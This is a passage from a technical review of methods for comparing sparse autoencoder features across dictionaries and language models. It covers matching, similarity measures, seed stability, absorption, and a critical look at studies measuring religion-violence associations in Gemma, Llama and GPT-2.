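Any of these similarities can be used to pair up the features of two dictionaries. Many-to-one matching gives each feature in the first dictionary its most similar feature in the second, even if another feature has already taken it. One-to-one matching uses each feature once and chooses the assignment $\pi$ with the largest total similarity:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_j \mathrm{sim}\left(j, \pi(j)\right)$$

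A standard method called the Hungarian algorithm finds this assignment efficiently. The two kinds of matching come apart when one dictionary splits a concept that the other keeps whole, as in this invented example:

| | Dictionary B: Islam and mosques | Dictionary B: cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary A: Islam | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Dictionary A: mosques | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Many-to-one matching pairs both features in A with "Islam and mosques", for an average similarity of 0.85. One-to-one matching must pair one of them with "cooking". It pairs the mosque feature with "cooking" because that gives the higher total similarity (0.9 + 0.2 rather than 0.8 + 0.1), and the average falls to 0.55. The mosque feature then appears to have no counterpart, even though dictionary B represents mosques. For dictionaries of different widths, many-to-one matching is therefore the fairer test of whether a group is represented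 at all, while one-to-one matching is better for testing whether individual features recur.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, match features one-to-one twice, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. They call a feature "shared" only if both matchings give it the same counterpart and both cosines are at least 0.7, and otherwise they call it an "orphan". Their dictionaries had equal widths, and the fraction of shared features was essentially unchanged when they used the most similar feature instead of the Hungarian match. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) reports the shared feature ratio, which is the number of shared features divided by the dictionary's width.

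Some studies report only how often the two matchings agree, which is a weaker result. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) points out that both matchings can give the same counterpart because it is the best one available, even if the cosines are moderate. The strict count also has a limitation, because it depends on how the SAEs were trained. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens, all for the same language model, Gemma-2-2B. The share of strict matches was 2 percent after 5 million tokens and 29 percent after 50 million, although reconstruction quality differed little.

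SAEs can also match partly because they started from the same weights. Google DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that they had used one random seed to initialize every SAE in Gemma Scope. Some of the agreement between Gemma Scope's base and instruction-tuned dictionaries may therefore come from their shared initialization.

### Whole-space measures

Matching treats each feature separately. Whole-space measures test whether many features are arranged similarly in both models, for example whether Islam lies closer to Christianity than to furniture in each. Lan and colleagues pair features by activation correlation, then stack the decoder directions of $p$ pairs as the rows of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, so that row $i$ of each belongs to the same pair. The rows of $X$ and $Y$ can have different lengths.

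Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) measures how well a linear formula can relate the two arrangements:

1. Decompose each matrix, $X = U_X S_X V_X^{\top}$ and $Y = U_Y S_Y V_Y^{\top}$, and keep only the columns of $U_X$ and $U_Y$ that account for most of the variation.
2. Find weights $a$ and $b$ that make $U_X a$ and $U_Y b$ as highly correlated as possible.
3. Repeat for further combinations that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and average the correlations $\rho_i$:

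$$\mathrm{SVCCA} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\rho_i$$

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances instead. It computes the distance between every two features within each model and then checks whether the two models rank those distances in the same order:

$$D_{ij}(X) = \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert, \qquad \mathrm{RSA} = \mathrm{rank\ correlation}\left(D(X),\, D(Y)\right)$$

RSA usually gives lower scores than SVCCA. For one pair of middle layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70 and the RSA score was 0.195, though both were far above the scores for randomly paired features.

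These scores apply only to the feature pairs that remain after filtering. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose most activating tokens shared no keyword, and many-to-one pairs. Typically about 20 percent of the pairs remained. A score could therefore be high even if one of the models had no feature for Muslims.

Low scores can mislead too, especially when researchers apply these measures to raw activations instead of features. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, proved that RSA scores then depend on both which features a model has and how it packs them into its activation vector. If two models pack the same $n$ features into $m$ dimensions in unrelated random ways, the expected score is roughly $m/(m+n)$. For 16,384 features in 2,304 dimensions, that is about 0.12,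 even though the models share every feature. In simulations, pairs of models that shared only some of their features could score higher than a more compressed pair that shared all of them. Real models probably don't pack features in unrelated ways, so the effect should be smaller for them.

### Models with different activation sizes

Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 entries in its activation vector and Gemma-2-9B has 3,584, so the dot product of two of their decoder directions is undefined. Several other measures still work:

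| Measure | What it needs | Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared feature numbers | One dictionary | Not possible |
| Jaccard overlap of feature sets | One dictionary, or a matching between two | Possible after matching by activations |
| Decoder cosine | A common activation space | Possible only with a learned map |
| Activation correlation | The same text and tokenizer | Possible |
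| SVCCA and RSA on directions | Features that are already paired | Possible after pairing by activations |

A learned map is a matrix that converts one model's activation vectors into the other's. It is fitted on text that both models have processed, and here it would have about 8.3 million entries. Any error in the map changes the cosines, so a low cosine could mean that the feature has no counterpart or that the map is poor.

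### Chance and unrelated-prompt baselines

An overlap score means little without a baseline. One option is to draw the sets at random. Two random sets of 20 features from a dictionary of 16,384 share, on average,

$$\frac{20 \times 20}{16{,}384} \approx 0.024$$

features, which gives a Jaccard overlap of about $0.024/40 \approx 0.0006$. By this standard, a single shared feature is already notable, since it would happen by chance only about 2.4 percent of the time.

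This baseline is much too easy to beat, because features that respond to almost any text or to the sentence pattern appear in both sets. If 10 of the 20 features for "This is the Quran" also appear for "This is the stapler", the overlap is 0.33, more than 500 times the random baseline, even though the shared features have nothing to do with Islam.

The same problem appears in real text. Karne compared the features active at the last token of different sentences, using dictionaries of 16,384 features for Gemma 3 27B. An English sentence and an unrelated Russian one had an average overlap of 0.13, more than 200 times the random figure. The overlap was 0.39 with a Russian version of the same content and 0.63 with an English paraphrase. Shared meaning therefore raises the overlap, but an overlap of 0.13 is not evidence of shared meaning.

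The unrelated sentences in that test also differed in wording and language. Group prompts often share a sentence frame, which probably raises the overlap further. A fair baseline for "This is the Quran" is a set of prompts about unrelated things in the same frame, such as "This is the stapler". A researcher comparing two models would then check whether the Quran features in one overlap more with the Quran features in the other than with the stapler features. Repeating the comparison with "This is the Bible" would show whether the extra overlap is specific to Islam or common to religion.

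Whole-space measures need their own baseline, which Lan and colleagues obtained by shuffling the pairs. This baseline rises as the number of features falls. For one pair of Pythia layers, shuffled pairs had an average SVCCA score of 0.05 for a category with 228 features and 0.15 for one with 24. A set of features for a single social group would usually be small, so a seemingly good score may be little better than chance.

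### What set overlap shows about categories

Even with a fair baseline, the overlap between two feature sets may not reflect how people group things. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this with word lists from classic psychology studies, which sort words such as hawk and penguin into categories such as birds. They put each word into the frame "This is a …" and collected the features active on the word itself. They then grouped the words by the Jaccard overlap of their feature sets and compared the groups with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance.

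In Gemma 3 270M, set overlap scored between 0.379 and 0.463 at the best layer, depending on the dictionary, while cosine similarity between the raw activations scored 0.471. The gap was wider in Llama-3.1-8B, where set overlap scored about 0.30 and the raw activations about 0.43. In the 4B, 12B and 27B versions of Gemma 3, some dictionaries did slightly better than the raw activations. Set overlap therefore captures a good deal of category structure, but usually no more than the raw activations do.

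Feature overlap fails to capture finer distinctions. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, but the overlap between a word's features and its category's features had almost no correlation with these ratings. If the same is true of social groups, which the study did not test, the overlap between "nurse" and "woman" would be a poor measure of how strongly a model associates the two.

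The sets are also sensitive to small changes in wording, even when a noun still refers to the same kind of object. Bolik and colleagues put up to five adjectives before each of 200 nouns, as in "yellow shovel", and found that the noun typically lost 20 to 60 percent of its original features, with larger losses as they added adjectives. The TopK rule would cause some losses by itself, but the main results come from dictionaries that use JumpReLU. Absorption by more specific features doesn't seem to be the main cause either, since dictionaries designed to reduce absorption showed similar losses.

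These losses occur within one model and one dictionary. If a set of 20 features loses 8 and gains 8 others, the old and new sets share 12 of 28 distinct features, an overlap of 0.43. A researcher who used "a Muslim" for one model and "a young Muslim" for another could get a score that low even if the models were identical.

Many of the losses are smaller than they appear when features are counted only as active or inactive. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60 percent of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer. Bolik and colleagues found that about 80 percent of these features' scores on the noun were close to zero before the sparsity rule was applied, and few were strongly negative. A small change in the activation can push a feature with a score near zero across its threshold, so comparing scores from before the sparsity rule would help distinguish features that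 narrowly missed their threshold from those that stopped responding.

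## How much features change when only the autoencoder is retrained

An SAE starts training from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. Two SAEs trained on the same model and text but from different seeds end up with different dictionaries of features. Because the language model is identical, any features that don't match are noise to someone comparing models. A difference between a base model and its instruction-tuned version is only interesting if it is larger than this noise.

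### Same model, same text, different seed

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the seed. Under their strict rule, two SAEs share a feature only if it matches in both the encoder and the decoder. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their features. On Pythia-160M, SAEs with about 32,000 features shared 42 percent.

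Most of the other features had little in common with their assigned counterparts, so the cosines form two clusters, one of close matches and one of largely unrelated pairs. Even a feature that is easy to interpret may not reappear in a retrained SAE. For example, one Pythia SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given only the feature's description could tell which passages activated it with 86.5 percent accuracy. Yet the feature's assigned counterpart in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the cosine between the two was 0.10.

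Training more SAEs finds some of the missing counterparts, but slowly. Across nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35 percent of the features in a given SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The trend suggests that some features would remain unmatched even with many more seeds.

Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap when the SAE had more features or a larger $k$, and more overlap with longer training. The older ReLU type of SAE has no fixed $k$. It sets negative scores to zero, and a penalty during training keeps the remaining scores small. ReLU SAEs were more consistent across seeds than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity, and earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found more than 90 percent of features shared. One possible reason is that TopK has an abrupt cutoff, where a tiny change in score can switch a feature on or off, which may allow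 training to reach more different solutions.

### How often each feature comes back

A comparison of two SAEs gives one figure for the whole dictionary. For a study of a social group, it would be more useful to know the chance that a particular feature reappears. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated this by training 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They took one SAE as the reference and checked each of its features against the other $N = 95$:

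$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(d_i,\, d_j^{(s)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ in the reference SAE, and $d_j^{(s)}$ is that of feature $j$ in SAE $s$. The term in the sum is 1 if SAE $s$ has a feature close enough to feature $i$ and 0 otherwise, so $\hat{p}_i$ is the fraction of retrainings in which feature $i$ reappears.

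The average $\hat{p}_i$ was about 0.75, but few features were near the average. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappeared in almost every run ($\hat{p}_i \geq 0.95$) and unstable if it reappeared in almost none ($\hat{p}_i \leq 0.05$). Roughly half the features were stable and a tenth were unstable.

The average of 0.75 is not directly comparable with 30 or 42 percent because the matching rules differ. Gerasimov and colleagues ignore the encoder and accept any sufficiently similar decoder direction. The models, layers and dictionary widths also differ. SAEs have no single noise level, so a study has to measure its own with the same matching rule that it uses to compare models.

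The sparsity rule makes a large difference, as these results for one GPT-2 layer show. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable (%) | Stable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3 | 81.0 |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3 | 61.9 |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8 | 52.2 |
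| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4 | 62.0 |

The ReLU SAE is by far the most stable but reconstructs the activations less well. JumpReLU, the type used in Gemma Scope, is between ReLU and TopK in stability and reconstructs almost as well as TopK.

Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it leveled off at about 8 percent, even after 10 billion tokens. Results also varied between language models. In TopK SAEs with 16,384 features for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, 1.3 percent of features were unstable and 56.3 percent stable. In one layer of Pythia-160M, widening the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features raised the unstable share from 6 to 47 percent. In an early layer of GPT-2, the same change lowered it from 22 to 9 percent. So wider dictionaries are not always less stable, although they were in the SAEs Paulo and Belrose tested.

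### What stable and unstable features contribute

Stable features contribute much more than unstable ones to the reconstruction and to the model's next-word predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable features from the reconstruction, then random sets of unstable features. They made the unstable sets four times as large because unstable features fire less often, on 0.18 percent of tokens compared with 0.44 percent for stable features. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to both the reconstruction and the predictions.

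Unstable features tend to respond to spelling, such as words that start with "Tor", while stable features more often respond to phrases and meanings, such as "so as to" or words about peace and calm. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11 percent of those for stable features. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 could tell stable and unstable features apart with 88 percent accuracy.

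This is mildly encouraging for group features, since a feature for Muslims responds to meaning rather than spelling. But many studies signal race or ethnicity through names alone, and some of the unstable features respond to parts of names. The removal test could also miss important group features because it averages over general text. A feature that matters a lot in sentences about one small group would barely affect the result.

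Features need a stability check even when their descriptions are good. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Some features still had descriptions that predicted their activations well, but very few features reappeared across seeds. The conference abstract of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* recommends stability across seeds as a "faithfulness filter" for this kind of work.

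### Why a subspace can recur when its features do not

An unstable feature need not be meaningless. Two SAEs can represent the same region of the activation space and divide it up differently. Suppose that three features in one SAE have the directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and that a second SAE has these three instead:

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3},\tfrac{2}{3},-\tfrac{1}{3}\right),\quad \left(\tfrac{2}{3},-\tfrac{1}{3},\tfrac{2}{3}\right),\quad \left(-\tfrac{1}{3},\tfrac{2}{3},\tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

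Both sets consist of perpendicular directions and span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest cosine between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is 0.67, so none match at a cutoff of 0.7.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable features of one SAE were concentrated in roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 available dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of its stable features. The main dimensions that the unstable features occupied in one SAE also accounted for most of the unstable features in another, so the space they occupied largely stayed the same from seed to seed even though the individual directions changed.

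Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, but the plane itself recurred far more than chance would predict. This shows that individual features can change between seeds even when the plane containing them recurs, but not that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

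A missing feature for a social group is therefore weak evidence of missing information. If one SAE has separate features for Sunni Islam, Shia Islam and Sufism, a second might cover the same space with three mixtures of them. A feature-by-feature comparison would then find no matches, but comparing the spaces that the two sets span would show little change.

### Predicting stability from a single run

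Few researchers can train 96 SAEs, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether one is enough. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M, using three seeds, and called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs. The stable share was 64 percent at $k=64$ and 56 percent at $k=128$, but only 3.4 percent at $k=256$. At $k=256$ most features never fired, and only about 16 percent of those that did were stable.

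They then tried to predict which features would be stable from six statistics that need only one SAE, including how often a feature fires, how strongly it fires and how much the reconstruction worsens without it. At $k=64$, the six together gave an AUROC of 0.869, where 0.5 is chance. The best single predictor, at 0.816, was neighbor crowding, the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. Firing frequency alone gave 0.610.

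Features in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to offer more ways to rearrange the features. Crowding also makes accidental matches more likely, but they ruled these out by comparing activations. Stable features and their matches fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best candidates had correlations close to zero.

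This result is compatible with the idea that unstable features share a small subspace. The activation test covered only stable features, and a subspace of 450 dimensions has plenty of room for features to lie far apart.

The predictor also works on models it wasn't trained on. With the statistics rescaled for each new model, it scored 0.846 on Pythia-160M, compared with 0.852 for a predictor trained on that model. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772, compared with 0.823. In principle, a researcher could use it to estimate how likely a feature for Muslims is to survive retraining before comparing models. But Lim and colleagues have tested it only on TopK SAEs for four small models, and most public Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU.

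### Whether consistency can be improved

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the features a model truly uses. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic, arguing in *Position* that much of the inconsistency comes from poor choices of SAE type and settings, and that researchers should report consistency as routinely as reconstruction error. If features recur, other researchers can check a finding, or reuse a feature's description instead of interpreting every new dictionary from scratch.

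Their measure pairs the features of two dictionaries one-to-one and averages the pairs' cosine similarities, ignoring sign. For TopK SAEs, the score was 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma 2 2B. They also give a theoretical reason to be optimistic about stability. An SAE's features are unique, apart from their order and scale, if it uses exactly $k$ features per input, reconstructs the data perfectly and sees varied enough data, and if one further mathematical condition holds. Real SAEs do not reconstruct perfectly, so the result does not strictly apply to them.

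Song and colleagues rank the SAE types in the opposite order to Paulo and Belrose. Their standard ReLU SAEs scored only 0.47 on Pythia-160M and 0.57 on Gemma 2 2B, well below TopK, partly because many ReLU features almost never fired, which pulled down the average. They also chose the settings that gave each type its best score. For TopK on Pythia, this was $k=20$, the smallest value they tried, which favors TopK because its features become less stable as $k$ grows. Gerasimov and colleagues, like Paulo and Belrose, found ReLU more stable, so the ranking seems to depend on the settings and on how rarely firing features are counted.

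An average cosine of 0.8 can also occur when many matches fail. If 80 percent of pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest had 0.2, the average would be 0.80, even though a fifth of the features had no real counterpart.

Still, SAEs can be made more consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, kept those that reappeared most often, and briefly trained a new SAE from them. The new SAE had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary one and reconstructed the activations about as well. Researchers also seem to be testing for consistency more often. For example, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports how many features are shared across seeds under Paulo and Belrose's rule.

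### Wider dictionaries, splitting and absorption

Two SAEs for the same model often differ in width as well as seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared ReLU SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features for the same layer of GPT-2. In the wider SAE, 657 features, or 43 percent, had no close match in the narrower one. One of these features responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbors in the narrower SAE had cosine similarities of only about 0.3. The narrower SAE also reconstructed text containing that phrase unusually badly, so it was missing the information and not just storing it in other features.

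Other features in wide dictionaries are finer versions of features in narrow ones, a pattern called feature splitting. Wide dictionaries also merge concepts. Leask and colleagues give the example of a narrow dictionary with one feature for each of three colors and three shapes, which needs two active features to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so it needs only one active feature. Training favors the combinations because they use fewer active features. Similarly, a wide dictionary might represent "Muslim woman" with one feature where a narrow one uses "Muslim" and "woman". Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width is correct and that researchers should choose one to suit the task.

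Absorption is harder to notice. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Gemma Scope that fires on words starting with "s" but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" fires instead, and its decoder direction includes some of the "starts with s" direction. The model still has the information that "short" starts with "s", even though the obvious feature for it doesn't fire.

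Absorption happens because SAEs are trained to use few active features. The word "short" always starts with s, so separate features for the word and its first letter would both have to be active. If the SAE adds the "starts with s" direction to the "short" feature, it gets the same reconstruction with one active feature. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they fired independently, but when one fired only in the presence of another, it switched off the general feature whenever the specific one was active. They found absorption in every SAE they tested on language models, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. They warn that absorption makes features unreliable for tracking things like bias.

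The table shows how this could affect an invented "religion" feature:

| Text about | Narrow dictionary | Wide dictionary with splitting | Wide dictionary with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Muslim family | Religion | Islam | Islam |
| A Christian family | Religion | Christianity | Religion |
| A Hindu family | Religion | Hinduism | Religion |

Splitting may leave no overlap with the narrow dictionary for any of the three groups, while absorption leaves full overlap for Christians and Hindus and none for Muslims. A researcher could easily conclude from the absorption result that the model's representation of Muslims is less stable, when the only difference is in how the SAE assigns the groups to features.

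A decoder comparison might not catch this. Suppose the "Islam" feature is the sum of the religion direction and a perpendicular part specific to Islam. If the two parts are equally long, the feature's cosine with "religion" is 0.71, just above the usual cutoff. If the specific part is twice as long, the cosine is 0.45, and the two features no longer match.

Absorption probably isn't the main reason that features change from seed to seed. A larger $k$ should reduce absorption, but Paulo and Belrose found that it reduced the overlap between seeds. Absorption is mainly a concern when the two dictionaries also differ in width or sparsity.

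### An example with ten group features

Suppose a researcher finds ten features for a social group in a base model, but only three have a match in a separately trained SAE for the instruction-tuned version. The other seven may be missing because tuning changed how the model represents the group, or because the second SAE learned different features when it was trained.

But suppose that each feature would have had only a 0.3 chance of reappearing if the researcher had retrained the SAE on the base model itself. This is roughly Paulo and Belrose's figure for Llama 3 8B. If the ten outcomes are independent, the probability of exactly $m$ matches with no change in the model is

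$$P(m) = \binom{10}{m}\, 0.3^m\, 0.7^{10-m}$$

| Matches | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (%) | 2.8 | 12.1 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 20.0 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 1.1 |

Three matches is the expected result, and anything from zero to six is unremarkable. The comparison therefore gives no evidence that tuning had any effect, but ten features are too few to rule one out. If tuning had halved each feature's chance of matching to 0.15, three matches would still occur 13 percent of the time.

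The conclusion depends heavily on the 0.3 chance of a match. If the chance were 0.75, the average that Gerasimov and colleagues found for GPT-2, the researcher should expect seven or eight matches. Three or fewer would happen only about 0.4 percent of the time, so the same result would be strong evidence of a change. SAEs that start from the same weights, as Gemma Scope's apparently do, may also match more often than these figures suggest.

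Independence is also a strong assumption. Features for one group are related, and if the SAE divides up religion differently, several of them may disappear together. In the extreme case, all ten features match 30 percent of the time and none of them match 70 percent of the time. Even a modest correlation of 0.2 between the outcomes raises the standard deviation from 1.4 matches to 2.4.

The calculation also gives every feature the same chance of reappearing, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues found that many features reappear almost always and some almost never. If three of the ten features always reappear and the other seven never do, retraining always gives three matches, and losing even one of those three in the tuned model would suggest that tuning had an effect. It is therefore best to retrain the base model's SAE several times, identify the stable group features, and look for those in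 the tuned model.

### Whether rarely mentioned groups have less stable features

None of these studies tested features for social groups separately, but several looked at how often features fire. Song and colleagues give the clearest results, for a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M:

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Average cosine with match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
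| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

A feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens falls in the second row. Features in that row match less well on average than common features, but they vary widely (a standard deviation of about 0.3), so many still match well.

Song and colleagues suggest that an SAE with limited capacity uses it for common concepts. In their artificial data, the number of features for a cluster of concepts grew roughly as the cluster's frequency to the power 1.4. A cluster half as common as another would therefore have about 38 percent as many features.

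The relationship with frequency is less simple in the other studies. Paulo and Belrose also found that the rarest features tended to have no counterpart, but many of the unmatched features fired more often than those that matched in every SAE. Lim and colleagues found that frequency was a weak predictor, and leaving it out of their six statistics made no difference. However, they excluded features that fired fewer than about 76 times per million tokens, which removes the whole range of the first two rows above, where frequency seems to matter most.

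Features for rarely mentioned groups may therefore be less stable, but nobody has shown this directly. How often a feature fires can also differ from how often people mention a group. For example, a small religious minority might have no feature of its own, so text about it would activate only a general feature for religion. That feature could be stable without distinguishing the minority from any other.

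## What studies of social groups found across models

No published study appears to have matched individual features for a named social group in one model with features in another, whether between a base model and its instruction-tuned version or between model sizes. Researchers have instead run the same procedure on several models and compared the results, such as which group scores highest or the effect of removing a feature. These results can agree even if the models share no individual features.

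Two studies come closer to matching features directly, though neither is about a social group. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) passed 84 prompts through a base model and its instruction-tuned version and encoded both with the same SAE, which activates 64 features at a time. On average, 18 of the 64 were the same in both models, a Jaccard overlap of about 0.16. Five features that the study linked to political topics fired only occasionally in the base model, and the study describes them as absent in the tuned one. However, one of the five responded to prompts about a healthy breakfast and buying a car as well as to abortion, so its absence is weak evidence about politics. A poor SAE fit to one of the two models would also lower the overlap by itself.

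*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used a crosscoder, a type of SAE trained on two models at once, to compare Llama with Qwen. It found a feature for agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives only in Qwen, and one for American exceptionalism only in Llama. The design reserves part of the dictionary for each model, so some features will count as exclusive no matter how similar the models are.

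### Five religions in five models

Simbeck and Mahran made the broadest comparison of social groups, studying Christianity, Islam, Judaism, Buddhism and Hinduism in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B. They chose 12 or 13 terms for each religion, such as "mosque", "hijab" and "Ramadan" for Islam, and put each into a short sentence like "This is a mosque". They then used Neuronpedia to find the 20 features that each sentence activated most. They did the same with 12 terms related to violence, including "terrorist", "bomb" and "massacre".

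They then made three counts for each model. The first is how many features recur across the prompts for one religion, which they take as a sign of how coherent the model's concept of that religion is. The second is the number of distinct features for all the religious prompts together. The third is the number of features that a religion shares with the violence terms. To compare models, they turned the third count, $O_r$ for religion $r$, into a Violence Association Index:

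$$\mathrm{VAI}_r = 100 \times \frac{O_r}{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{q=1}^{5} O_q}$$

A score of 100 is the average for the five religions in that model.

| Model | SAE sets used | Features within one religion | All religions | Islam and violence | Other religions and violence | VAI for Islam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2 | 45–61 | 145 | 42 | 35–38 | 113 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3 | 37–43 | 51 | 45 | 36–37 | 117 |
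| Gemma-2-9B | 1 | 16–17 | 18 | 22 | 17 | 122 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 2 | 36–43 | 117 | 28 | 24–27 | 110 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 11–19 | 43 | 12 | 10–11 | 109 |

Islam has the highest index in all five models. If the top religion in each model were picked independently and at random, the chance of the same one leading in all five would be 1 in 625.

However, all five models received the same terms, so they are not independent tests. If a word on the Islam list shared features with a word on the violence list for some incidental reason, it could raise Islam's score in every model. The lists also contain different kinds of words. Several Buddhist and Hindu terms, such as "vihara" and "yajna", are rare in English and may activate features for word fragments more than features for religion, while "burka" and "hijab" often appear in political news.

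Islam's lead is also very small in two models. In Llama, it shares 12 features with the violence terms, while the other religions share 10 or 11. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, it shares 28, and Judaism shares 27. Replacing a single term could change which religion ranks first in either model. Simbeck and Mahran don't report repeating the count many times with random subsets of the terms, which would show how stable the ranking is.

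Most of the shared features may have nothing to do with violence. In Gemma-2-9B, the four other religions each share exactly 17 features with the violence terms, and the prompts for any one religion have 16 or 17 features in common. The most likely explanation is that about 17 features respond to any sentence starting "This is a". Simbeck and Mahran used identical sentences so that these background features would affect every religion equally. This preserves the ranking, but the background features still affect the size of the index. Without those 17 features, Islam would share five with the violence terms and the other religions none, which would raise Islam's index from 122 to 500. If Llama had 10 background features, removing them would raise Islam's index there from 109 to 200. The index may therefore differ between two models only because one has more background features. A baseline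 of neutral prompts would have shown how many there are.

A second measure only partly agrees with the first. Simbeck and Mahran collected the texts that most strongly activate each religion's features and counted how many contain a crime-related word, such as "terrorist", "attack" or "shooting". The table gives the percentages.

| Model | Christianity | Islam | Judaism | Buddhism | Hinduism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
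| GPT-2 small | 6.43 | 6.88 | 6.74 | 6.72 | 7.13 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.87 | 2.02 | 1.82 | 1.73 | 1.87 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.77 | 2.98 | 2.75 | 2.73 | 2.68 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 2.44 | 3.46 | 2.20 | 2.12 | 2.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.52 | 3.23 | 2.54 | 3.26 | 4.44 |

Islam has the highest rate in the three Gemma models, but Hinduism has the highest in GPT-2 and Llama, and in Llama Buddhism is also slightly ahead of Islam. Simbeck and Mahran suggest that the models' training data explains the difference. The text used for the SAEs could also matter, since it was the same for all the Gemma models and different for GPT-2 and Llama. GPT-2's rates are about two to four times as high as those of the Gemma models for every religion, which looks more like a difference between text collections than in how the models represent religion.

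Thus, only a ranking repeats across the five models, and only on one of the two measures. Simbeck and Mahran did not match features between models, so the 42 features that link Islam to violence in GPT-2 could be about entirely different things from the 12 in Llama.

### Why the tuned Gemma model seems to have more religion features

Of these results, the comparison between Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-9B-IT comes closest to testing the effect of instruction tuning. The tuned model has more than twice as many features within each religion, and 117 for all religions together, compared with 18 in the base model. Simbeck and Mahran describe the base model's representation of religion as the most compact, possibly a sign of efficient abstraction.

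The choice of SAEs is a simpler explanation. For the base model, the study used one set of SAEs with 16,384 features each. For the tuned model, it used a set of that width and another with 131,072 features per SAE. Across the five models, each religion has 11 to 19 features with one set of SAEs and 36 to 61 with two or three. Each religion also has about 7,000 to 10,000 example texts for the models with one set and 18,000 to 24,000 for the others, so the counts seem to pool everything that Neuronpedia returned.

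The number of sets does not fully explain the feature counts, since Gemma-2-2B has three sets but only 51 features for all religions together. Dictionary width may also contribute, because the tuned model's second dictionary is the widest in the study and wide dictionaries tend to split a general religion feature into specific ones. The layers may differ too, since Gemma Scope covers only three layers of the tuned model and Simbeck and Mahran do not report restricting the comparison to matching layers. A fairer comparison would use the 16,384-feature dictionaries at those three layers for both models.

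*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) counted features linked to software tools and warns that counts from different SAEs are not directly comparable. In its comparison, instruction tuning raised the number of tool-specific features in a one-billion-parameter model but left it nearly unchanged in a four-billion-parameter model.

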